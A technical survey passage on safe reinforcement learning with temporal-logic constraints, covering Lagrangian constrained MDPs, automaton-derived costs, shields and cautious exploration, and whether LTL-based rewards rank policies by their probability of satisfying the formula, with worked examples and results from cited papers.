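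*Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch, 2024) makes the score one stage of a longer process. The designer proves a model safe, derives a monitor from it, and uses the monitor's graded score to train a neural network. A verification tool then checks whether the network satisfies the monitor's formula for all possible inputs. Where it doesn't, the monitor stays in place during operation and replaces unsafe actions. Training on the score is meant to make these replacements rare. Mitsch also proposes deriving the goal reward from a proof. For example, a proof that a car can get through a junction contains a measure of progress, and the agent could be rewarded for progressing faster than the proof guarantees. The paper sketches the process but doesn't test it.

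Mitsch says a negative score means the action will inevitably lead to a violation unless a safe action replaces it. This is a stronger claim than the lemma establishes. Suppose the car in the worked example is 50 metres from the sign and holds its speed for one step. The score is −0.1, but 48 metres remain and the car needs only 46 if it then brakes fully. The critical distance allows for a car that accelerates during the step, so the score is conservative as training feedback and can be negative for a milder action from which the car can still recover.

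The final check on the network is the most developed of these later stages. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) verify trained networks against ModelPlex formulas. Most network verification tools handle only linear constraints, so the method includes a step that extends them to nonlinear ones. The speed controller would need that step because its critical distance depends on the square of the speed.

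## Keeping the constraint apart from the task reward

Qian and Mitsch add their safety score to the driving reward, so a violation that saves enough time can still increase the total reward. Other researchers keep the constraint separate from the task reward. Some score each violation, set a limit on the total score, and increase the penalty for violations during training until the agent stays within the limit. Others work out in advance which actions could break the constraint and use a shield to block them. A shield works from the first step of training, but the agent may never learn why the blocked actions were wrong.

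### A price that rises until the agent complies

The standard model for this approach is the constrained MDP, which adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the same quantity with costs in place of rewards. For the delivery car, the cost could be 1 for each second above the speed limit. The designer chooses the permitted number of seconds directly, instead of looking for a weight that produces it.

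A Lagrangian method turns this into a problem that an ordinary learner can work on:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and a large enough $\lambda$ makes the policy's score as low as one likes. If the policy keeps to the limit, the lowest score comes from $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the task reward. In practice the program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

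$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

In the earlier example, the trip to the depot scored 2.8 points at a legal 50 km/h and, before any penalty, 6.4 points at 100 km/h. A fixed penalty of 0.12 per second of speeding cuts the fast trip to 2.1 points, so the car does better to drive legally. Now suppose the operator doubles the cost of time to 0.2 points per second. The legal trip scores −4.4 and the fast one −1.5, so the same penalty no longer deters speeding. With a limit of zero and $\eta = 0.001$, each round in which the car speeds for 36 seconds raises $\lambda$ by 0.036:

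| Round | $\lambda$ | Fast trip | Legal trip | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | −1.5 | −4.4 | fast |
| 2 | 0.156 | −2.8 | −4.4 | fast |
| 3 | 0.192 | −4.1 | −4.4 | fast |
| 4 | 0.228 | −5.4 | −4.4 | legal |

A higher cost of time would only delay the switch.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises only in response to violations, so the agent has to break the rule before the penalty becomes large. The limit also applies to an average, so a car that may speed for four seconds per trip on average could speed for 36 seconds on every tenth trip. A limit of zero rules this out, but then $\lambda$ can never fall, because no policy can speed for less than zero seconds. If gusts of wind sometimes push the car over the speed limit, $\lambda$ keeps rising however carefully the car drives.

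### Costs from an automaton

The seconds-of-speeding cost depends only on the current state. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses an automaton to compute costs for constraints on sequences of events. The designer describes the forbidden behaviour as a pattern, such as "left, right, left, right" for a robot that should not dither. A function translates each step into a symbol, the automaton reads the symbols, and a table assigns a cost to each automaton state. The agent observes the automaton state as well as the environment state.

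If only the violating state has a cost, the agent gets no warning. Quint and colleagues therefore add a potential-based term, which charges the agent for moving towards a violation and refunds it for moving away. The potential of an automaton state $q$ is

$$\Phi(q) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\mathbb{E}[t_v(q)]/t_{\text{base}}},$$

where $t_v(q)$ is the number of steps from $q$ to the next violation, which the program estimates from recent runs. With $t_{\text{base}} = 40$, a state that is typically 80 steps from a violation has a potential of 0.25, and one that is 10 steps away has a potential of 0.84.

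The method was tested on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, using a standard learning algorithm (PPO) with a Lagrangian penalty. Showing the agent the automaton state lowered the total cost over training in 11 of the 12 tasks and the final violation rate in nine. In one box-pushing task, violations fell from 50 to 4 per cent of an unconstrained agent's level, while the return fell from 69 to 55 per cent. In three tasks with a car-like robot, the constrained agent barely did the task, earning less than 4 per cent of the unconstrained return with or without the automaton state.

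The rule in these tasks was to avoid touching hazards, which requires no memory. The automaton state probably helped the network because it encoded how close the nearest hazard was. The potential-based cost improved the results only when the penalty had a small weight.

### Why agents ignore a sparse constraint

Liveness requirements cause a different problem. For example, a robot might have to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region and never enter a blue one. The automaton accepts only after the robot has visited all three, which random exploration rarely achieves. If the robot can also collect small task rewards from the start, it may learn to collect only those and never discover the constraint reward.

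Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, study this case. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, they want the one with the highest task reward. They start from a constrained problem and show that one fixed multiplier is enough. The learner maximises

$$\mathcal{R}_\pi + \lambda V_\pi, \qquad \lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)},$$

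where $\mathcal{R}_\pi$ is the task return and $V_\pi$ is the return from automaton acceptance, discounted only at accepting visits. The theorem assumes a gap of at least $\epsilon$ in $V_\pi$ between the best policies and all the rest. With task rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\lambda$ must exceed 1,000. The designer rarely knows $\epsilon$, so Shah and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by experiment. The constraint thus ends up in a weighted sum after all, though with a weight meant to put compliance first.

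A large weight doesn't help an agent that never reaches acceptance. Cycle Experience Replay gives such an agent credit for partial progress. Before training, the program lists every minimal path through the automaton to an accepting state, and every minimal path from one accepting state to the next. After each episode it does the following:

1. It compares the run with each path and awards $1/n$ for each transition on that path, where $n$ is the path's length. Each transition counts only once until the next accepting visit.
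2. It picks the path with the highest total.
3. It assigns that path's rewards to the steps that earned them.

In Shah and colleagues' example, the robot visits red and then green before the episode ends. This run earns 1/2 on a path that requires red, then yellow and green at the same moment, and 2/3 on a path that requires red, green and yellow in turn. The program uses the second path. This choice matters because some paths through an automaton are physically impossible, such as those that require the robot to be in two separate regions at once. Where the labels come from measurements, the program can also reward the change in margin towards the next transition, so the robot earns some reward for getting closer to green.

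The experiments used three simulated settings: a point moving on a plane with the red, yellow and green regions, a robot that must keep visiting four coloured zones, and a robot that must keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. Each cell gives the average number of accepting visits per run, followed by the task reward:

| Training signal | Plane | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
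| Cycle Experience Replay plus task reward | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| Plain acceptance reward plus task reward | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| Plain acceptance reward only | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |

With the plain acceptance reward, the agent pursued the task reward and ignored the constraint in all three settings. Removing the task reward helped only a little, so it was only part of the problem. Shah and colleagues also tried two margin rewards on the zones and the buttons, one from Li and colleagues and one from Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, but neither produced any accepting visits.

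Agents that obey the constraint collect less task reward, and the weight still matters. On the plane, an agent with $\lambda = 100$ never reached acceptance and collected 62.7 points of task reward. With $\lambda = 300$, the agent made 2.0 accepting visits and collected 37.2 points, and with $\lambda = 400$ it made 2.1 visits and collected 34.3. The steep change between 100 and 300 suggests that a designer has to find a threshold weight, but that the exact value above the threshold matters less.

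### Constraints that must hold with certainty

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) considers only policies that meet the constraint with probability 1. Its constraints include everything LTL can express. The paper shows that there may be no best policy among those that qualify. Suppose a car earns a point for every second on a scenic road and must eventually enter the depot. The car can always earn more by arriving one second later, but it breaks the rule if it never arrives.

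A policy can still satisfy the constraint and get arbitrarily close to the best reward. Zeitler and colleagues prove this by constructing a policy that follows the highest-reward policy for $k$ steps, staying in states from which the constraint can be satisfied with certainty, and then switches to a policy that satisfies it. Discounting keeps the loss from switching small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most 1 point per step, all the reward after step 1,000 is worth less than 0.005 points at the start. For pure safety constraints, some policy achieves the best reward exactly.

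In their experiments they put the constraint back into the reward, with a penalty that they calculate instead of tuning:

$$r' = -\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $T$ the length of an episode. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 200$, the penalty is about −746. Discounted from the last step back to the first, it is −100, which cancels the most that the agent could ever earn. A policy that always breaks the constraint therefore can't come out ahead. A policy that breaks it in one run in a hundred might, because late violations then reduce its expected return by only about 1 point.

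The tests used simulated aircraft that follow a leader. At each step the agent chose between a safe controller and an experimental one, earning a point for the experimental one. The aircraft also had to reach a target region. In the hardest task, two aircraft had to keep visiting the region without coming too close to each other. To make this task finite, the program ended the episode as a success with a small probability after each round of visits, so more rounds gave the agent a better chance of escaping the penalty.

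| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for safety only | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| PPO, full penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic, full penalty | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Constrained policy optimisation, separate cost | 100% | 0% | 12% |

These success rates are evidence against keeping the constraint separate from the task reward, since the calculated penalty did better with PPO. But the comparison was uneven. The constrained method had about 2 million training interactions and the others about 8 million, though its results had stopped improving in two of the three tasks. Unlike the penalty method, it is also designed to limit violations during training.

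### Limiting the worst moment instead of the total

Totalling the cost may itself make a constrained MDP hard to learn. To estimate it, the learner must predict how many violations will follow an action, although for a strict safety rule it only matters whether there will be any. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, replace the total with the lowest safety margin on the rest of the run:

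$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\min_{t \ge 0} c(s_t, a_t)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $c$ is the margin for the current automaton state's safety condition, which can change during the task, as in "avoid the obstacle area until you have reached the first goal". One network, $Q^r$, estimates the return of each action, and a second, $Q^c$, estimates the lowest margin that will follow. The agent takes the action with the highest return among those with a positive safety estimate:

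$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,Q^c(s,a) > 0} Q^r(s,a).$$

If one action has an estimated return of 8 and a safety estimate of −0.2, and another has a return of 6 and a safety estimate of 0.3, the agent takes the second. It would do so even if the first action's estimated return were 8,000. But the safety estimate is an average. If the lowest margin after an action is 0.2 in nine runs and −1 in the tenth, the average is 0.08, so the action passes.

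To cope with sparse rewards, Manganaris and colleagues use hindsight experience replay, which treats the place the robot reached as if it were the goal, so the robot can learn from failed attempts. They tested the method in simulation on a point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. On the nine combinations of robot and task with a safety condition, it succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of test runs. Two alternatives, ending the episode at each violation and subtracting 1,000 points for each unsafe step, succeeded in at most 15 per cent.

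Hindsight replay and the use of the lowest margin both contributed to the method's success. Without hindsight replay, the average success rate fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent across all tasks except an endless-loop task. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the lowest margin with a conventional total cost, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four limits. The alternative methods used neither idea, so their poor results don't show the effect of the constraint alone.

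Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move a robot arm through three points in a storage cabinet without touching the walls or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated tests, and they then ran it on the physical arm. The simulation matched the cabinet's geometry exactly, so the physical run was an easy test of whether the policy transfers to reality.

### A separate loss for satisfying the formula

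The methods so far learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs and can't try anything out. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, leave the recorded rewards as they are and add the constraint to the training loss:

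$$L = \alpha L_{\varphi} + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathcal{D}}, \qquad L_{\varphi} = -\log \hat{P}(\varphi).$$

The term $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ measures how badly the network predicts the recorded runs. The other term depends on $\hat{P}(\varphi)$, an estimate of the probability that runs the network generates satisfy the formula $\varphi$, which is written in a version of LTL for finite traces.

An ordinary automaton is in a single state at a time, so a small change in the network usually leaves the verdict unchanged, and the training algorithm can't tell how to adjust the network. Ansarifard and colleagues use a soft automaton, which spreads its probability over several states. Suppose a robot must never enter a bomb cell, and the network gives a 10 per cent chance of a bomb at the first step and 20 per cent at the second. The probability that the automaton ends in its safe state is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,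 and the loss is 0.33. Lowering the second risk to 10 per cent raises the probability to 0.81 and cuts the loss to 0.21. The training algorithm can therefore calculate which change in the network would reduce the loss most.

Ansarifard and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two kinds of network. A Decision Transformer predicts only actions, so it needed a separate learned model to predict the resulting states. In the version published in July 2026, they report that without the extra loss, the Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every test. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a formula that required it to avoid bombs and reach a goal, it did both every time. A Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states as well as actions, improved much less. Its success rate rose from 35 to 50 per cent when it only had to avoid bombs, and from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent when it also had to reach a goal.

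Ansarifard and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps a network that predicts its own states can lower the loss by predicting safer states without choosing safer actions. The results come from only two or three training runs per setting, and they depend heavily on the weight $\alpha$, which again sets a trade-off that someone has to tune. In the June 2026 preprint, weights up to 0.4 made no difference to the Decision Transformer, but in the published version a weight of 0.4 was enough to avoid every bomb.

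### How to compute a shield

All these methods allow violations while the agent is learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) try to prevent them by computing before training which actions are safe. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment moves, the agent responds, and the agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. A program starts with the set of all safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment could force the agent out of the set, until no more need removing.

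For example, a car is approaching a cliff on a road divided into cells. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, up to a top speed of 3, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it is one cell from the edge at speed 2, it can slow only to 1, which still takes it over the edge, so the program removes that state. If it is three cells from the edge at speed 3, braking as hard as possible leads to the state just removed, so the program removes this one too, although the car is still on the road. If it is four cells from the edge at speed 3, it can stop in time only if it brakes at once, so the shield allows only braking there.

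Alshiekh and colleagues offer two places to put the shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With a policy $\pi$ that assigns probabilities to actions, *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the result of filtering as

$$\pi^{S}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a),$$

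where $S(s,a)$ is 1 for safe actions and 0 for others, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the policy assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions and the shield blocks the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. When no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

The guarantee depends on a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues' model can be coarse and leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every outcome that could happen. If the car brakes less well on ice and the model leaves ice out, the shield can let the car go over the cliff. If the model allows for ice everywhere, the shield makes the car drive slowly even on dry roads. Manganaris and colleagues cite the need for such a model as a reason to learn the safety estimate instead. A shield of this kind also covers only safety requirements, so it would let the car stay parked forever.

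In a random environment, every action may carry some risk, so a shield that allowed no risk could block every action. The designer can instead set a threshold for how much risk the shield allows. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground next to lava under a shield with a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the agent has to stay. In another task, the shield is designed for the worst-case behavior of an opponent that chases the agent, and the agent quickly learns to reach its goal without first having to learn how to escape.

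### What a shielded agent learns

An agent that never experiences a violation has no data on how bad one would be. In Q-learning, if all the table entries start at zero and the shield always blocks "drive on" near the cliff, that entry stays at zero. If braking brings a small penalty for lost time, its entry falls below zero, so driving on looks like the better action once the shield is removed.

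*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found this kind of dependence in a two-player game of Snake. Agents with a shield earned more reward during training than an agent without one. But in tests of 1,000 unshielded games, run every 10,000 steps, the agent trained without a shield avoided violations better. Subtracting 100 points for each blocked action didn't close the gap. When all the agents played with a shield, they did about equally well.

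*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) seems to show the opposite. The researchers trained agents that couldn't observe their full state, and either removed the shield after 1,000 episodes or phased it out gradually. These agents still performed better than those that had never had a shield, especially when the shield was phased out. It had led them to a rare reward early on, and they retained what they had learned about reaching that reward.

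The two results are compatible because the Snake experiment tested whether agents had learned to avoid violations, while the other tested how well they did at the task. In the second experiment, too, the only agents that never broke the safety rule were those with an active shield. A shield seems to help an agent find its goal without teaching it the constraint. This lack of learning is a minor drawback if the shield stays in place during operation, but a serious one if the shield relies on information available only in a simulator.

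The case for enforcing constraints is strongest for physical robots. An agent that learns only from penalties has to violate a constraint at least once, and a drone may not survive its first violation. Shields that learn from accidents reduce the number of repeats, but some accidents still have to happen before the shield can learn from them.

### Exploring cautiously and meeting deadlines

A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may lack a complete model from which to compute a shield. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) gives the agent only limited knowledge of its own dynamics and a view of what is safe nearby. The agent uses these to work out a "safe padding", a set of states and actions that it currently considers safe enough to explore. As it observes the results of its actions, its estimates improve and the padding widens. The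 paper compares this process to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands, and hovers a little longer each time. An automaton still provides the reward for the task.

The agent can therefore start without the global model that a shield requires, but its safety early in training depends on the accuracy of its initial estimates. The padding can also exclude manoeuvres that the finished policy will need, and the agent can't learn them until the padding widens enough. Hasanbeig and colleagues' guarantees about the learned policy are asymptotic, so they concern the end of learning.

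Fulton and Platzer's 2018 shield relies on a proof instead. As long as the car's motion matches the verified model, the shield allows only actions that pass the ModelPlex check, so the safety proof applies throughout learning, even when the agent chooses badly among those actions.

These shields keep the agent away from bad states, whereas many practical rules require it to get somewhere in time. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* extends enforcement to STL formulas with deadlines and moving targets. For a single target, the program calculates the time to spare:

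$$b = \tau - \frac{\text{distance} + u_{\text{target}}\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $u_{\text{target}}$ the target's top speed, $u_{\max}$ the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ the strongest disturbance. Suppose a charging station is 40 metres away and can move at 0.5 metres per second. The robot can move at 2 metres per second against a disturbance of up to 0.5, and it has 50 seconds left. In the worst case it has to cover 65 metres at 1.5 metres per second, which takes 43.3 seconds and leaves 6.7 to spare. While there is enough time, the agent explores freely. As the spare time runs out, the program adds the smallest correction to the agent's action that will still get it there. For several targets, it also subtracts the time needed to travel between them.

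In simulation, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps. It satisfied the formula 99.56 per cent of the time over all of training. When it had to visit two moving targets and a charger, the rate was 95.2 per cent. Most failures were late arrivals, because the program relaxes a deadline when the robot can't move fast enough. The researchers prove a bound on the delay. The robot earned less task reward than an unconstrained one because it had to leave the rewarding area to recharge. The method assumes a robot that can move in any direction at any moment, which a car can't do. The learner trains on the corrected actions, but the researchers didn't test what the policy would do without the corrections.

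### Combining feedback with enforcement

Penalties and shields can be combined. Quint and colleagues add a simple filter to their automaton costs. Before the agent acts, the program checks whether the chosen action would move the automaton into a violating state, and if so substitutes the next best action. For example, an agent that has just gone left, right and left can't go right. This check needs no model of the environment because the forbidden pattern involves only the agent's own actions. To prevent a collision, the filter would have to predict where the action leads.

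The cautious method of Hasanbeig and colleagues instead uses the automaton reward for the task and the padding for safety, so the agent might not avoid danger without the padding unless the designer also writes the safety rule into the formula. In Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, the feedback trains the filter, so the filter is least reliable at the start of training, when a computed shield would be most useful.

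Mitsch's 2024 proposal relies on training to make a monitor's interventions rare. A flat penalty for blocked actions wasn't enough to do this in Snake, so it seems worth checking whether the training has worked. A designer can log how often the shield intervenes, and test the policy without it in a simulator, to find out how much of the agent's compliance depends on the shield.

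## Does the highest-scoring policy comply most often?

A learner searches for the policy with the highest expected score, but the designer wants the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. A reward is faithful if these are the same policy. Most automaton rewards are faithful only if the designer sets some parameter correctly, and the correct value depends on facts about the environment that the designer usually doesn't know. A reward for the average margin by which the agent satisfies the formula can favour the wrong policy however its parameters are set.

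### A slow certainty and a quick gamble

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every step it spends in an automaton's accepting loop. Policy A always reaches the loop, but only after 30 steps. Policy B enters the loop at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise never gets there. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$, their expected returns are

$$U^{A} = \frac{\gamma^{30}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad U^{B} = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}.$$

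At $\gamma = 0.9$, A scores 0.42 and B scores 5, so the learner picks B, which fails half the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, A scores 74 and B scores 50, so the learner correctly picks A. The order changes at the threshold where $\gamma^{30} = 0.5$, which is about 0.977. If A needed 100 steps, the threshold would be 0.993. If A needed 30 steps but B succeeded nine times in ten, it would be 0.9965. A safe discount factor therefore depends on how many steps A needs and how often B succeeds.

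A better-designed reward can't remove this dependence either. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) cites a proof by Rajeev Alur and colleagues that every translation from LTL to discounted rewards made without the transition probabilities fails to preserve the best policy in some environment.

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove two theorems about their accepting-frontier reward. The first is that if a satisfying policy exists, Q-learning with a suitable discount finds one in the limit. But they count a policy as satisfying if it has any probability above zero of meeting the constraint, so policy B in the example would qualify.

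The second theorem is the one a designer needs. It states that the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. The proof writes the return as a product,

$$U^{\pi}(s) = M(s) \cdot \Pr(s^{\pi} \models \varphi),$$

where the factor $M(s)$ has to be the same for every policy. With ordinary discounting at 0.9, the factor would have to be 0.42 for A and 10 for B. At 0.99 it would have to be 74 and 100. The proof therefore fails for an ordinary discount factor. It comes close to working with the discount that Hasanbeig and colleagues offer as an option, which applies only when the agent receives a reward. A and B then share the factor $1/(1-\eta)$, because the 30 steps of waiting cost nothing.

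### Rewards for frequency

Moving an ordinary discount factor closer to 1 doesn't always help. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions. The safe action leads to a loop that passes through an accepting state every second step. The risky action leads with probability $\alpha$ to a loop that does so at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Their returns are

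$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma},$$

so the risky action scores higher whenever $\alpha(1+\gamma) > 1$. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses the example with $\alpha = 0.99$, and the risky action then wins at every discount factor above about 0.01.

Voloshin and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no constant discount factor avoids the problem once $\alpha$ exceeds one half. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the safe action scores higher if $\gamma$ is below 0.67. But with $\gamma$ that low, a reward 30 steps away counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of its value, so policy A in the previous example would lose by a huge margin.

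*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example. A robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, but a loose electrical wire blocks the passage between rooms A and B. The robot can retrace its steps to get round the blockage, or it can try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of destroying itself. If all the passages take equally long, a round takes six passages without the repair and four after it. The safe robot completes 0.167 rounds per passage, while the robot that attempts the repair averages 0.8/4, or 0.2. A reward for each completed round therefore favours the repair, although attempting it lowers the chance of patrolling forever from 1 to 0.8. Hahn and colleagues instead maximise the satisfaction probability first and use the discounted reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. With this ranking,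 Q-learning found the safe route.

### The counterexample to Rabin rewards

Sadigh and colleagues (2014) stated a theorem that their Rabin-automaton reward leads to a fully compliant policy wherever one exists. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) used a four-cell grid to show that the theorem is false.

The robot starts in the top left cell. The top right and bottom left cells are goals, and the bottom right cell is forbidden. The robot can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. It must eventually settle in one of the two goals. It can easily do this by going once and then resting in whichever goal it reaches.

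A Rabin automaton for this formula has two acceptance pairs, one for each goal, and Sadigh and colleagues' method trains on the reward for a single pair. Suppose the pair is the one for the top right cell. A robot that lands in the bottom left goal gains nothing by staying there under this reward, so it sets out again. It returns to the start with probability $1-p$ and enters the forbidden cell with probability $p$. Its chance $V$ of reaching the top right cell is therefore

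$$V = p + (1-p)^2\, V = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The other pair gives $1/(1+p)$. With $p = 0.5$, both pairs give two thirds, although some policy succeeds every time. The designer can't choose the right pair in advance, because chance decides which goal the robot should accept.

In a second counterexample, the formula needs only one pair, and that pair forbids nothing. One action is certain to satisfy the formula. But when a risky action has more than a one-half chance of a lucky outcome, the policy with the highest average reward takes that action instead, as in the example of Voloshin and colleagues.

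### Turning acceptance into arrival

Hahn and colleagues fixed the reward with two changes. They replaced the Rabin automaton with an LDBA, which has a single acceptance condition, so there is no Rabin pair to choose, and they added an exit. Each time a run makes an accepting transition, it exits with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues with probability $\zeta$. The learner maximises the probability of reaching the exit. A run that would keep making accepting transitions forever eventually exits with probability 1. A run that would make only $n$ of them exits with probability $1-\zeta^n$, which is 4.9 per cent for five transitions and $\zeta = 0.99$.

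The time between accepting transitions no longer affects the score. Policy A scores higher than policy B because it reaches the exit with probability 1 rather than 0.5, whether it needs 30 steps or 30,000. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, the alternating loop also scores higher than the risky one.

Let $a$ be a policy's true satisfaction probability and $f$ the average number of accepting transitions it makes before the run settles into its final pattern. The probability $p(\zeta)$ of reaching the exit then satisfies

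$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

The score is never lower than the probability of compliance, and it exceeds that probability by at most $(1-\zeta)f$. If this excess is smaller than the gap in compliance between the most compliant policy and the next, the highest-scoring policy is also the most compliant. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works, because only a policy that never fails can reach the exit with probability 1.

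For other formulas, the threshold again depends on the environment. A patrol robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down after each round will certainly break down one day, so its satisfaction probability is zero. At $\zeta = 0.99$, it still reaches the exit before breaking down with probability 0.91, so it would outscore a robot that patrols forever in 90 per cent of runs and fails at once in the rest. At $\zeta = 0.9999$, the first robot's score falls to 0.09.

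Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states, including both counterexamples, and a model checker confirmed the learned maximum probabilities. One model showed how the method can fail in practice. The agent had to choose between a chain full of accepting transitions that ended in failure and a chain with none that ended in success. In theory the second chain scores higher at every $\zeta$. But if the first chain had 20 accepting transitions, its score at $\zeta = 0.5$ would be 0.999999, too close to 1 for Q-learning to distinguish the two chains. At low values of $\zeta$ the program treated the chains as equally good and mixed them, so it satisfied the formula half the time. At higher values it chose the second chain, though its estimate for the first reached the true value of zero only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

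A high $\zeta$ also delays the reward. At 0.9999, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the exit. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives 1 point for every accepting transition, whether or not the run then exits. The expected total, multiplied by $1-\zeta$, equals the probability of reaching the exit, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The paper also shows that the exit is unnecessary, because the learner gets the same expected total if it discounts by $\zeta$ only when it earns a reward.

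### Discounts that depend on the automaton state

Hasanbeig and colleagues adopted essentially the same discount as an option in 2023. Voloshin and colleagues, who call it eventual discounting, proved how much compliance it can lose:

$$\sup_{\pi}\Pr(\pi \models \varphi) - \Pr(\pi_\gamma^* \models \varphi) \;\le\; 2\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\,\sup_{\pi} O_\pi.$$

Here $\pi_\gamma^*$ is the highest-scoring policy, and $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits in the runs of $\pi$ that fail. If $O_\pi$ is at most 5 for every policy, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest-scoring policy's probability of complying is at most 0.1 below that of the most compliant policy. For the robot that breaks down after about 1,000 rounds, the bound is 20, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

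*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors, $\gamma_B$ in accepting states and a value $\gamma$ closer to 1 elsewhere. Each visit to an accepting state earns $1-\gamma_B$, so a run that stays in accepting states forever scores exactly 1. With $\gamma_B = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward is 0.1 per visit. Policy A, which takes 30 steps to reach the loop, scores $0.99^{30} = 0.74$ and policy B scores 0.5, so the two are ranked correctly. But if A needs 100 steps to reach the loop, it scores only 0.37 and ranks below B.

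Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the limit. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability, provided that

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0.$$

The condition means $\gamma$ has to approach 1 much faster than $\gamma_B$ does. For example, a loop that passes through an accepting state every tenth step satisfies the formula with certainty, but it scores only 0.56 when $\gamma_B = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. It scores 0.92 when $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$. If the two discounts were equal, the loop's score would approach 0.1 instead of 1 as they approached 1, and the learner would again be maximising how often it visits accepting states.

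Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning can get stuck when $\gamma$ is set to 1 outside accepting states, as in eventual discounting. A table entry that starts at 1 can stay at 1, like the satisfaction estimate for the parked car. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each update of the best action lowers the value a little until it reaches zero, but this discount can mislead the learner about slow policies.

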